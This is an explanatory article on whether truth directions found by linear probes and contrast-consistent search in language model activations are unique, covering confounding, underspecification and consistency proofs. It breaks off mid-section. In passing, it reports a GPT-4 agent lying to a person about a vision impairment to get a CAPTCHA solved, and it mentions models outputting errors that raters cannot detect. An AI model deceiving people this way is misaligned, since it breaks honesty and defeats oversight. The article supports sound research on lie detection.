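# Non-uniqueness of truth-like directions in language model activations

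## What is a truth direction, and what would it mean for there to be only one?

A language model, a program that predicts text, computes long lists of numbers as it processes a sentence. In many models, these numbers differ in a regular way between true and false sentences. A truth direction is a direction in the space of those numbers along which true and false statements separate, at least for the statements tested. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for one without labelling any statements as true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, seeks a direction that gives confident and opposite scores to the two opposite answers to a question. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements and found directions that often carried over from one topic to another.

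Many researchers hope that some truth direction represents the model's own beliefs, so that they could read those beliefs regardless of what the model outputs. Showing that a direction separates true statements from false ones well is not enough to establish this, because many directions may separate the same statements equally well, and some may do so by tracking a property other than belief.

### Activations, directions and probes

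A model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using that vector's previous value and information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

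An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Researchers looking for truth directions usually keep one activation per statement at a given layer, the one over the last word or the full stop. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation over the full stop in "The earth is round." can reflect the whole sentence, while the one over "The" cannot.

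Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Each would then be a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). To project an activation onto a direction, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. Say "Paris is in France." has the activation (2, 1) and "Paris is in Japan." has (1, −2). Their projections are

- 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 for the true statement
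- 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0 for the false one

With a threshold at zero, the arrow sorts the two correctly. A linear probe is a classifier of this kind: it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares the result with a threshold. Poulis and Crovella's version, a common one, subtracts the average training activation μ from the activation h, multiplies by a list of learned weights w, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

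p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w until p is near 1 for statements labelled true and near 0 for statements labelled false. If the average is zero and w is the arrow above, p is 0.88 and 0.27 for the two Paris statements. Making w longer would push these values towards 1 and 0 without changing its direction.

Accuracy is the share of statements a probe labels correctly, and it depends on the choice of threshold. If the true statements in a test scored 5 and 6 and the false ones 3 and 4, a threshold at zero would give an accuracy of 50%, even though every true statement scores higher than every false one. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering,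 0.5 is what guessing gives, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and then applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Between layers 4 and 10, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new plain statements. On negated statements their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The feature these early-layer probes detected therefore matched truth only in statements without the word "not".

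### What a probe might be tracking

A probe's high score shows that some property of the statements agrees with the labels, but not which property. The probe might track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether people commonly believe it, or whether the model is about to say it.

Truth, the model's belief, common belief and the answer the model is about to give can differ on a sentence like "Humans have exactly five senses." The sentence is false, since the body also senses balance and the position of its limbs, but many people believe it. A model might represent it as false and still answer "five" when a prompt asks for help with a young child's homework. A direction that tracked truth or the model's belief would then classify the sentence as false, while one that tracked common belief or the coming answer would classify it as true. If the model had learned the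 misconception, only a direction that tracked truth would classify the sentence as false.

A model's most likely next words can make even a very simple sentence false. Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model, rates "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which produces a false sentence. They built a separate dataset of likely and unlikely text to check that their directions did not simply measure how likely the text was.

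Belief is the hardest of the four to define. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and then uses that tag to work out its output. Probing alone can't establish this, because a probe can show that an activation contains information from which truth can be computed, but the model may never use that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a probe used the activations of an untrained network with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, with better than trivial accuracy.

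In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) imagine a forecaster whose only source on stock prices is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing everything the uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he neither believes them nor trades on them. A probe relates to a model roughly as the forecaster relates to the uncle. The probe is trained to match labels, so it will use any information in the activations that helps.

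Some researchers read the evidence more favourably. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may capture the model's own judgement of truth. It suggests that these probes may often do poorly at catching errors in text the model wrote itself because the model believes the errors. This could be right, but a probe that followed common belief would also miss many errors, so poor performance does not by itself favour the view that probes capture the model's own judgement.

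One reason to look for a model's beliefs, even though the labels record truth, is that training can lead a model to output things it represents as false. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn to output errors the raters cannot detect. Marks and Tegmark recount a case closer to ordinary lying, documented by OpenAI, in which an agent built on GPT-4 was trying to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, and then told the person that it had a vision impairment. A probe that tracked what the model was about to say would be useless here, because anyone can read the message. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want detectors for strategic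 deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They warn that identifying real examples already requires deciding what a model internally believes, which for current models is difficult at best and may have no determinate answer.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, combined with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to ten, being told the sum again doesn't help us find either number. If we also assume that one of them is three, the other must be seven.

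In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test each one, including a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed the logical function "exclusive or". Many incompatible explanations met their standards perfectly. They also ask whether uniqueness is necessary, since an explanation might be good enough if it supports prediction and control.

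Training a probe normally yields a single direction, but that direction is the output of one procedure on one dataset and may not be unique. To find out whether it is identifiable, we need to know which other directions would have passed the same test and how they would classify other statements.

**Redundancy** means that different directions give nearly the same true or false labels to statements. In the two-number example, the arrow (0.8, 0.6) gives the Paris statements 2.2 and −0.4, so it labels them exactly as (0.6, 0.8) does. A quarter of all possible arrows would do the same, so agreement on two statements is weak evidence of redundancy. The two arrows would label a third statement with activation (−1, 1) differently, because (0.6, 0.8) gives it 0.2 and (0.8, 0.6) gives it −0.2. Two directions are redundant only if they keep agreeing on new statements of every kind that matters.

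**Confounding** means that different features give the same labels on the data at hand but different labels on other data. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. Six statements are enough to show the same problem for truth.

| | Statement | True | Commonly believed | Contains the word "not" |
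|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris is in France. | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
| 3 | Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no |
| 4 | Paris is not in Japan. | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | Humans have exactly five senses. | no | yes | no |
| 6 | Humans do not have exactly five senses. | yes | no | yes |

Truth and common belief coincide on statements 1 to 4, so a probe trained on thousands of sentences like these would get the same score whichever of the two it tracked. They differ on statements 5 and 6, which involve a common misconception. The word "not" can also be a confounder, because in a dataset made only of pairs like 1 and 2, its absence would match truth exactly.

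One remedy is to add statements on which the rival features disagree. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this for the beliefs of historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They wrote statements that are all false today, some of which the character would have accepted and some rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

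This remedy is limited because researchers need statements with undisputed labels to train or test a probe on truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many other properties will coincide with truth on such statements, including "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Incorrect labels add to the problem. They found "Humans have five senses" in a published dataset of scientific facts, and noted that where labels follow popular opinion, a probe for popular opinion may score higher than a probe for truth.

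Separating belief from truth is harder still, because it requires statements the model is wrong about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. It then discards every question the assistant answers incorrectly. This suits its aim of testing whether probes can recover known facts during role-play. But default belief and truth always agree on the remaining questions, so they can't be used to determine which of the two a probe tracks.

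*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as **underspecified** if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but may behave very differently in deployment. This definition also covers a good deal of confounding. A narrower definition is more useful for truth directions, where underspecification means that many different labellings satisfy the search objective itself equally well.

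Suppose a researcher has no labels and requires only that a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Every column in the table satisfies this rule, but so do other labellings that match no recognizable property. The table has three statement-negation pairs, and each can be labelled in two ways, so there are eight acceptable labellings of the six statements. Every added pair doubles the number. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) calls the classifier found by contrast-consistent search under-specified for a closely related reason. The number of acceptable labellings that a linear probe can produce depends on the activations.

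Statements 5 and 6 show how underspecification differs from confounding. If they are correctly labeled, we can use them to detect a probe that follows common belief, because it gets both wrong. Without labels, we can't use them to distinguish that probe from one that follows truth, since both probes give the two statements opposite values. The right additional data can fix confounding, but underspecification requires a further assumption or a different objective.

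Redundancy may be harmless to someone who only wants to read a label, because if a hundred directions agree on every statement of interest, any of them will work. It becomes a problem when a researcher removes one direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes, because the others may still carry the same information. Confounding and underspecification are worse, because a probe can then track common belief, or some feature nobody has thought of, and still score very well on the test.

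How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it picks up something merely correlated with lying. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". Such claims require showing that the probe detects belief and not a feature that usually agrees with it.

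## How does contrast-consistent search find a direction without labels?

A supervised probe needs labelled statements, so nobody can train one on questions that people can't answer. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for such questions. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a question like "Are cats mammals?", and it doesn't need a label for which one is right.

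### Writing every question twice

The researcher takes a set of questions with two possible answers and writes each question out twice, once with each answer attached. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other pairs of answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the film review "I loved this movie." The model processes both texts without having to choose between the answers, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each.

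One half of every contrast pair is true and the other is false, and the method does not need labels showing which is which. Burns and colleagues did make limited use of labels when preparing some of the 2022 data. For news articles with four possible topics, for example, they used the label to pair the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one.

The two halves differ in their last word as well as in truth, and the last word is very easy to detect. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would look perfectly confident and consistent while carrying no information about the answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise observes that at least two directions satisfy the objective, one for truth and one for the last token. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" halves from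 the activation of each "Yes" half, then do the same separately for the "No" halves.

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one.

| Text | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
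| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" halves average (5, 0) and the "No" halves average (−5, 0). Subtracting each average from its own halves sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the only direction left to find is the one for truth.

The example works because "Yes" is right for one question and wrong for the other. If "No" were the right answer to every question, every "Yes" half would be (5, −1), their average would be the same, and subtracting it would leave zero. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but a researcher with no labels can't check for balance. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much this matters by training CCS on proposed solutions to school maths problems, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. When every training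 solution was correct, CCS did significantly worse than on a balanced set, as the argument predicts. When every solution was wrong, it did about as well as on the balanced set or better, which surprised them and suggests that real activations don't fully follow the pattern in the table.

### The probe and its loss

The probe has the same form as a supervised one, σ(w · h + b), where h is now the activation after subtraction and b is a single number that shifts the threshold. The same w and b apply to both halves of a pair. Call the score of the "Yes" half p+ and the score of the "No" half p−. If the scores are probabilities of being true, they should add up to 1. Training looks for the w and b that give the lowest average value, over all pairs, of the loss

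L = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two scores add up to 1, so it is zero for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one of the two scores is 0, so it is zero for a probe that gives 0 to everything. Adding the terms rules out both of these uninformative solutions.

| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
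|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows have the same loss. If "Yes" is the right answer, the probe in the top row scores the true text high and the false text low, while the probe in the second row does the opposite. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false.

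A probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same score p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1. This is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. Any probe that has found a confident and consistent feature should have a much lower loss, and CCS probes do on the questions used for training. But *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, a blog post reporting follow-up experiments, found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20. These probes had overfitted badly. They often scored both halves of a new pair as true, or both as false, but were still accurate, for a reason that the next step of the method makes clear.

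To train a probe, Burns and colleagues started from random weights and adjusted w and b over a thousand passes through the data to lower the loss. They did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. The starting point can affect accuracy considerably. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS thirty times per dataset on Llama-2-7b. Accuracy was 99% every time on statements about cities, but ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

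Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with one of the two terms removed. The confidence term alone did better than the consistency term alone, even though the consistency term carries the logical idea behind the method and the confidence term seems to be there only to stop the probe answering 0.5. On the city statements, the confidence term alone gave 98% accuracy and the consistency term alone gave 70%. On film reviews the figures were 81% and 60%, against 87% for the full loss. The consistency term alone still did poorly when they blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means. Their explanation is that a score near 0 or 1 requires w · h to be large in magnitude, which for a w of fixed length happens only when w points along a direction in which the activations are widely spread. The confidence term therefore makes the probe pick up whatever varies most in the data, which in well-made contrast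 pairs is often truth.

### From two scores to one answer

After training, p+ and 1 − p− are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

p(Yes) = ½ (p+ + (1 − p−))

If a probe gives p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2, the average of p+ and 1 − p− is 0.85, and the answer is "Yes". If it gives p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.7, the average is 0.6 and the answer is still "Yes", although the probe has rated two contradictory texts as probably true and its loss is 0.85, far worse than that of a constant guess. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p+ is larger than p−, which happens exactly when w · (h+ − h−) is positive, where h+ and h− are the activations of the two halves. The answer therefore doesn't depend on b or on any tendency to score both halves high, and a probe can get it right without assigning sensible probabilities.

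Minimising the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", and the loss can slightly favour the wrong end. Reversing the direction (and the sign of b) turns every score p into 1 − p and every "Yes" into a "No". For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02 because the confidence term favours low scores. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric confidence term, introduced by Farquhar and colleagues, that gives both directions a loss of 0.02.

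Burns and colleagues chose which end of the direction to count as "true" by computing test accuracy both ways and keeping the higher figure. This uses one bit of information from the test labels, so the whole procedure is not fully unsupervised. It also means that accuracy can't fall below 50%. Guessing by coin toss on 400 test questions would score about 52% on average under the same rule. Untrained probes with random weights do much better than coin tosses, so 50% is a poor baseline.

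They suggested a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without labels, but did not try it in the 2022 paper. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 is 237" in opposite groups. One of them must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. This works because an "and" statement is true only if both parts are true, whereas negation merely swaps true and false. It requires a model that represents the truth of compound statements. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. Even if the method always worked, it would only distinguish a feature from its opposite. A probe that followed common belief could also pass, because common belief treats "and" differently from "or" too.

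Most later users of CCS still set the sign with labelled examples. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, did so in its follow-up to CCS, as does *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output that includes CCS with its original loss. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that instead learns a rescaling of the scores to avoid the sign problem. A later implementation is a better choice for repeating the 2022 experiments, because *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* warns of major bugs in the code first released.

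### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. Their ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one text implies another, story endings, yes-no questions and physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest, and repeated this with about nine wordings of each task.

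*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares CCS with zero-shot prompting and a supervised probe. In zero-shot prompting, the researcher asks the model the question and takes the answer it gives the higher probability. A calibrated version shifts the threshold so that half of the predictions go to each answer, which corrects for a model that favours one of them. The supervised probe is trained on the same activations as CCS, but with the correct labels, and its accuracy serves as a rough upper limit for CCS. The averages exclude T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

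| Accuracy (%) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of the five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by four points on average and closed about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. More than half of the average gain came from T5. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much across wordings of a task.

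These models date from 2019 to 2021 and are very weak by today's standards, so the percentages are only of historical interest. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, is the only one of the six that reads and writes strictly from left to right, as today's chatbots do, and CCS reached just 61.7% on it. The paper was influential because it showed that unlabelled activations could give answers this good at all.

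A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same task. This is evidence against the idea that each probe had merely picked up a quirk of its own dataset, though Burns and colleagues recomputed the averages they subtracted for each new dataset. Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to train a good probe.

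A much simpler method did nearly as well. For every pair, Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations and found the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component. This averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, without using the loss at all. EleutherAI's follow-up shows why the two methods are close relatives. If a and b are the projections of the two halves onto some direction, then

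Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The left side is large when each half's projections are widely spread and when a high value for one half goes with a low value for the other. These conditions roughly match the confidence and consistency terms, respectively. Much of the success of CCS may therefore come from writing contrast pairs that differ in little besides truth, in which case any method that looks for the main remaining difference would also work.

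In the experiment closest to the paper's purpose, Burns and colleagues tried to make models output false answers. They put a list of absurdly answered questions before each prompt, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, hoping that a model would imitate the bad answers while still representing the right ones. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

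This is weaker evidence than it looks. The prefix had little effect on the zero-shot accuracy of most of the other models, and it lowered the accuracy of CCS by about three points on both DeBERTa and T0. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without making it imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations were used. CCS was robust on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

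### The premise that few features are consistent

Low loss shows that a direction gives confident and roughly opposite scores to the two halves of each training pair. Concluding that the direction represents truth also requires assuming, as Burns and colleagues explicitly do, that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

Because a vast number of labellings are logically consistent, the method needs a premise about language models. It assumes that a model's activations encode hardly any of these labellings in a form that a linear probe can read, and that truth is among the few. If so, a search for consistency will probably find truth, and a few extra bits of information, including the direction's sign, would be enough to identify it. If activations instead encode a great many consistent features, a low loss is almost no evidence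 of which one the probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues later argued against the premise with mathematical proofs.

The 2022 experiments give the premise only indirect support. High accuracy shows that CCS often found a direction that agrees with truth on these ten datasets. But the experiments did not include a search for a second consistent direction after the first was found, and the questions have answers that people already know, so truth and common belief rarely differ on them.

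Burns and colleagues also note that CCS can work only if the model can judge whether a text is true and actually does so while processing it, but they could not say when that happens. They did not test any model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable setup for it.

Burns went further in listing what the paper had not shown:

- that language models of the time had beliefs in any very meaningful sense
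- that CCS, or anything else, could tell what a model believes from what a human would say, in current or future models
- that future models will represent truth in a simple way on questions no human can answer, or that CCS could recover such knowledge
- that the method would catch a model that was actively deceiving people
- that the method was ready for use, since it still sometimes did no better than chance

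The second item matters most for anyone hoping to read beliefs from activations. Burns guessed that models of the time had a feature corresponding very roughly to what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond it. If so, CCS worked in 2022 by finding that feature, which it would need to avoid in a model that knows more than people do. Burns expected such a model to represent its own view as well, and proposed further tests, also without labels, to identify that view.

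## Do the laws of logic single out truth?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on one law of logic, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and on the premise that few features other than truth obey it. Farquhar and colleagues challenged the premise with two short proofs. The first shows that, for any set of yes-or-no answers to the questions, some probe gives those answers and fits the CCS objective perfectly. The second shows that, for any probe, even an imperfect one, and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The best defence of CCS starts from the fact that neither proof shows that a linear probe can produce those answers.

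### Any yes-or-no feature has a perfect probe

A rule h can assign 1 or 0 to every question on any basis, such as the correct answer (with 1 for "Yes"), whether the question contains a digit, or a series of coin tosses. For any such rule, a probe could score the "Yes" half of each pair at p+ = h and the "No" half at p− = 1 − h. The loss for a pair is (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)².

- In the consistency term, 1 − p− equals 1 − (1 − h), which is h. This is the same as p+, so the term is zero.
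- In the confidence term, either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller score is 0 and the term is zero.
- The probe's answer is the average of p+ and 1 − p−. Both equal h, so the answer is h.

The probe's loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so the probe is optimal. With the digit rule, it outputs "Yes" for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "No" for "Are cats mammals?" Both outputs are wrong, even though they are perfectly confident and consistent.

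A real CCS probe computes its scores with the function σ, which never reaches 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero. The other theorem, which covers imperfect scores, is therefore needed for real probes.

### The same loss for any set of answers

We can make any probe match any target list of answers by replacing each of its two scores p with 1 − p only where its answer differs from the target. Here the target is again the digit rule.

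| Question | p+ and p− before | Answer before | Target | p+ and p− after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | No | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.1, 0.8 | No | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 |
| Is Paris in Japan? | 0.2, 0.9 | No | No | 0.2, 0.9 |

The replacement reverses the answer because the average of p+ and 1 − p− becomes 1 minus its old value. For the question about cats, it goes from 0.85 to 0.15. An average of exactly 0.5 doesn't change. This exception is missing from the published proof, but it hardly matters in practice. The replacement also leaves the consistency term unchanged, because that term is the square of p+ + p− − 1 and the replacement only reverses the sign of that sum.

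The original confidence term causes a difficulty because it favours low scores, so the replacement in the top row would lower the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for their symmetric version, which squares the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. Replacing each p with 1 − p only reorders these four numbers, so the term keeps its value. With this version, every row of the table has a loss of 0.02 before and after the replacement.

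This repair discards nothing useful from the original loss. Reversing a pair lowers that loss if the pair's two scores add up to more than 1 and raises it if they add up to less, regardless of which answer is right.

If a probe trained on n questions reaches a loss of 0.02, then each of the 2ⁿ possible lists of answers has a probe with that same loss. The loss is therefore not evidence for one list over another unless something else rules out most of the lists.

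### Adding "and", "or" and "if"

Negation is only one law, and Burns and colleagues mention further consistency constraints as a possible improvement to CCS. To see how much these could achieve, take three sentences that logic alone doesn't connect:

- A: "Paris is in France."
- B: "Venus has a moon."
- C: "Humans have exactly five senses."

Logicians call a sentence atomic if it contains no smaller sentences. We can label each atomic sentence true or false any way we like, and the usual rules then determine whether each compound sentence is true. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, "B or C" is true if at least one part is, and "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false.

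| | A | B | C | A and B | B or C | If A then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false | false | false |
| 5 | false | true | true | false | true | true |
| 6 | false | true | false | false | true | true |
| 7 | false | false | true | false | true | true |
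| 8 | false | false | false | false | false | true |

All eight rows satisfy every rule, but only row 4 is correct. Row 3 matches the beliefs of someone who knows some geography and astronomy but believes the misconception about the senses, and row 5 assigns the wrong truth value to all three atomic sentences.

If we required only that each of the six sentences and its negation receive opposite values, 64 labellings would pass. The rules for "and", "or" and "if" reduce these to eight. One of the 56 they exclude is truth with every label reversed, which would label "A and B" true and A false. Adding more compounds can't reduce the eight further, because any row can be extended to cover them. Picking out row 4 requires three labels, one for each atomic sentence, which makes the search fully supervised. With twenty atomic sentences, over a million rows would remain.

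We could also add background facts, such as "no city is in two countries at once." This would exclude any row that placed Paris in both France and Japan. But such a fact is about the world, not a law of logic, so somebody has to supply it, just as they would a label.

The laws of probability don't single out truth either. If someone spreads a total probability of 1 over the eight rows and gives each sentence the combined probability of the rows in which it is true, the results automatically obey those laws, including P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Someone who puts 0.9 on row 3 and 0.1 on row 4 is therefore 90% sure that humans have exactly five senses without breaking any law of probability.

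CCS is stricter than the probability laws because its confidence term penalises uncertainty. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that scores a pair at 0.6 and 0.4. Moving the scores to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, whatever the model's own degree of confidence. At best, then, a CCS probe could recover what a model believes but not how strongly. A loss that rewarded probabilities that reflect the model's actual confidence would have to compare them with the right answers, which requires labels.

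Levinstein and Herrmann also argue more generally that coherence can't isolate truth, even if it includes all the standard axioms of probability. One of their examples is the property "true and commonly believed". The probability that a sentence x has this property and the probability that x is false or not commonly believed must add up to 1, just as the probability that x is true and the probability that x is false must.

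The property in that example passes the consistency test only where truth and common belief agree. A CCS probe scores both statements in a pair for the same property. "Humans do not have exactly five senses" is true but not commonly believed, so it lacks the property. Its negation also lacks the property because it is false. Both statements score 0, and the pair fails the test.

Their simpler example, "most people believe x", passes the negation test on any question where most people take a side, but it can fail the test for "and". Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Then most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one in three believes "A and B". So extra rules could exclude a probe that follows majority opinion, but not one that follows the beliefs of a single consistent person. Levinstein and Herrmann also list that property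 among those that might pass for truth.

Farquhar and colleagues think that language models contain many features of this kind. A model would predict internet text better if it represented what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each such set of beliefs would satisfy much the same consistency rules as the model's own. This is a conjecture, and their proofs don't depend on it. If it is right, stricter rules could be counterproductive, because a model, like a person, might hold inconsistent beliefs. A strict enough test would then reject the model's own beliefs and accept those of a more consistent imaginary character.

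They compare their result with earlier work by Locatello and colleagues (2019) on disentangled representations, in which a separate number stands for each independent factor behind the data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture. No method seems able to identify such a representation without supervision. For example, suppose the numbers for size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we get two new numbers that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each new number mixes size with brightness, but we can't tell from the statistics that the old axes were the right ones.

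### What a linear probe can express

A defender of CCS can accept all this and reply that CCS searches only the labellings that a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can produce, and that activations contain only what the model has computed. If very few consistent labellings can be produced this way, the restriction to linear probes might single out truth even though the laws of logic don't. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems leave this open. The theorems prove that the probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

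The probe for the digit rule must give a high score to texts that contain a digit and end in "Yes", and to texts that contain no digit and end in "No". It must give a low score to the other two combinations. If one number in the activation records whether the text contains a digit and another records the last word, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and the probe has to separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. No straight line can do this, so the model would need to have computed a further number for the combination, called the exclusive-or of the two features.

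Truth has the same form in a contrast pair, because whether the text is true depends on both the right answer and the last word. There is an obvious reason for a model to compute whether a text is true, but not for it to combine digits with last words.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 forum post, examines whether models represent such useless combinations anyway. It reports experiments in which linear probes could read them. One commenter tried something similar on another model, combining the sentiment of a product review with whether the name Alice or Bob came before it. Probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but the combination with at most 75%. Someone else pointed out that a probe can reach about 75% just by computing "or", which agrees with exclusive-or in three cases out of four. One suggested explanation is that a model computes each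 feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would leave a faint trace of the combination in the activations. On this evidence, probes can sometimes read useless combinations, but the signal is usually faint.

### How many labellings fit 600 questions?

When there are few questions and many numbers per activation, a linear probe may be able to fit a labelling that the model doesn't meaningfully represent. The following count is an original calculation, not a result from Burns and colleagues or their critics.

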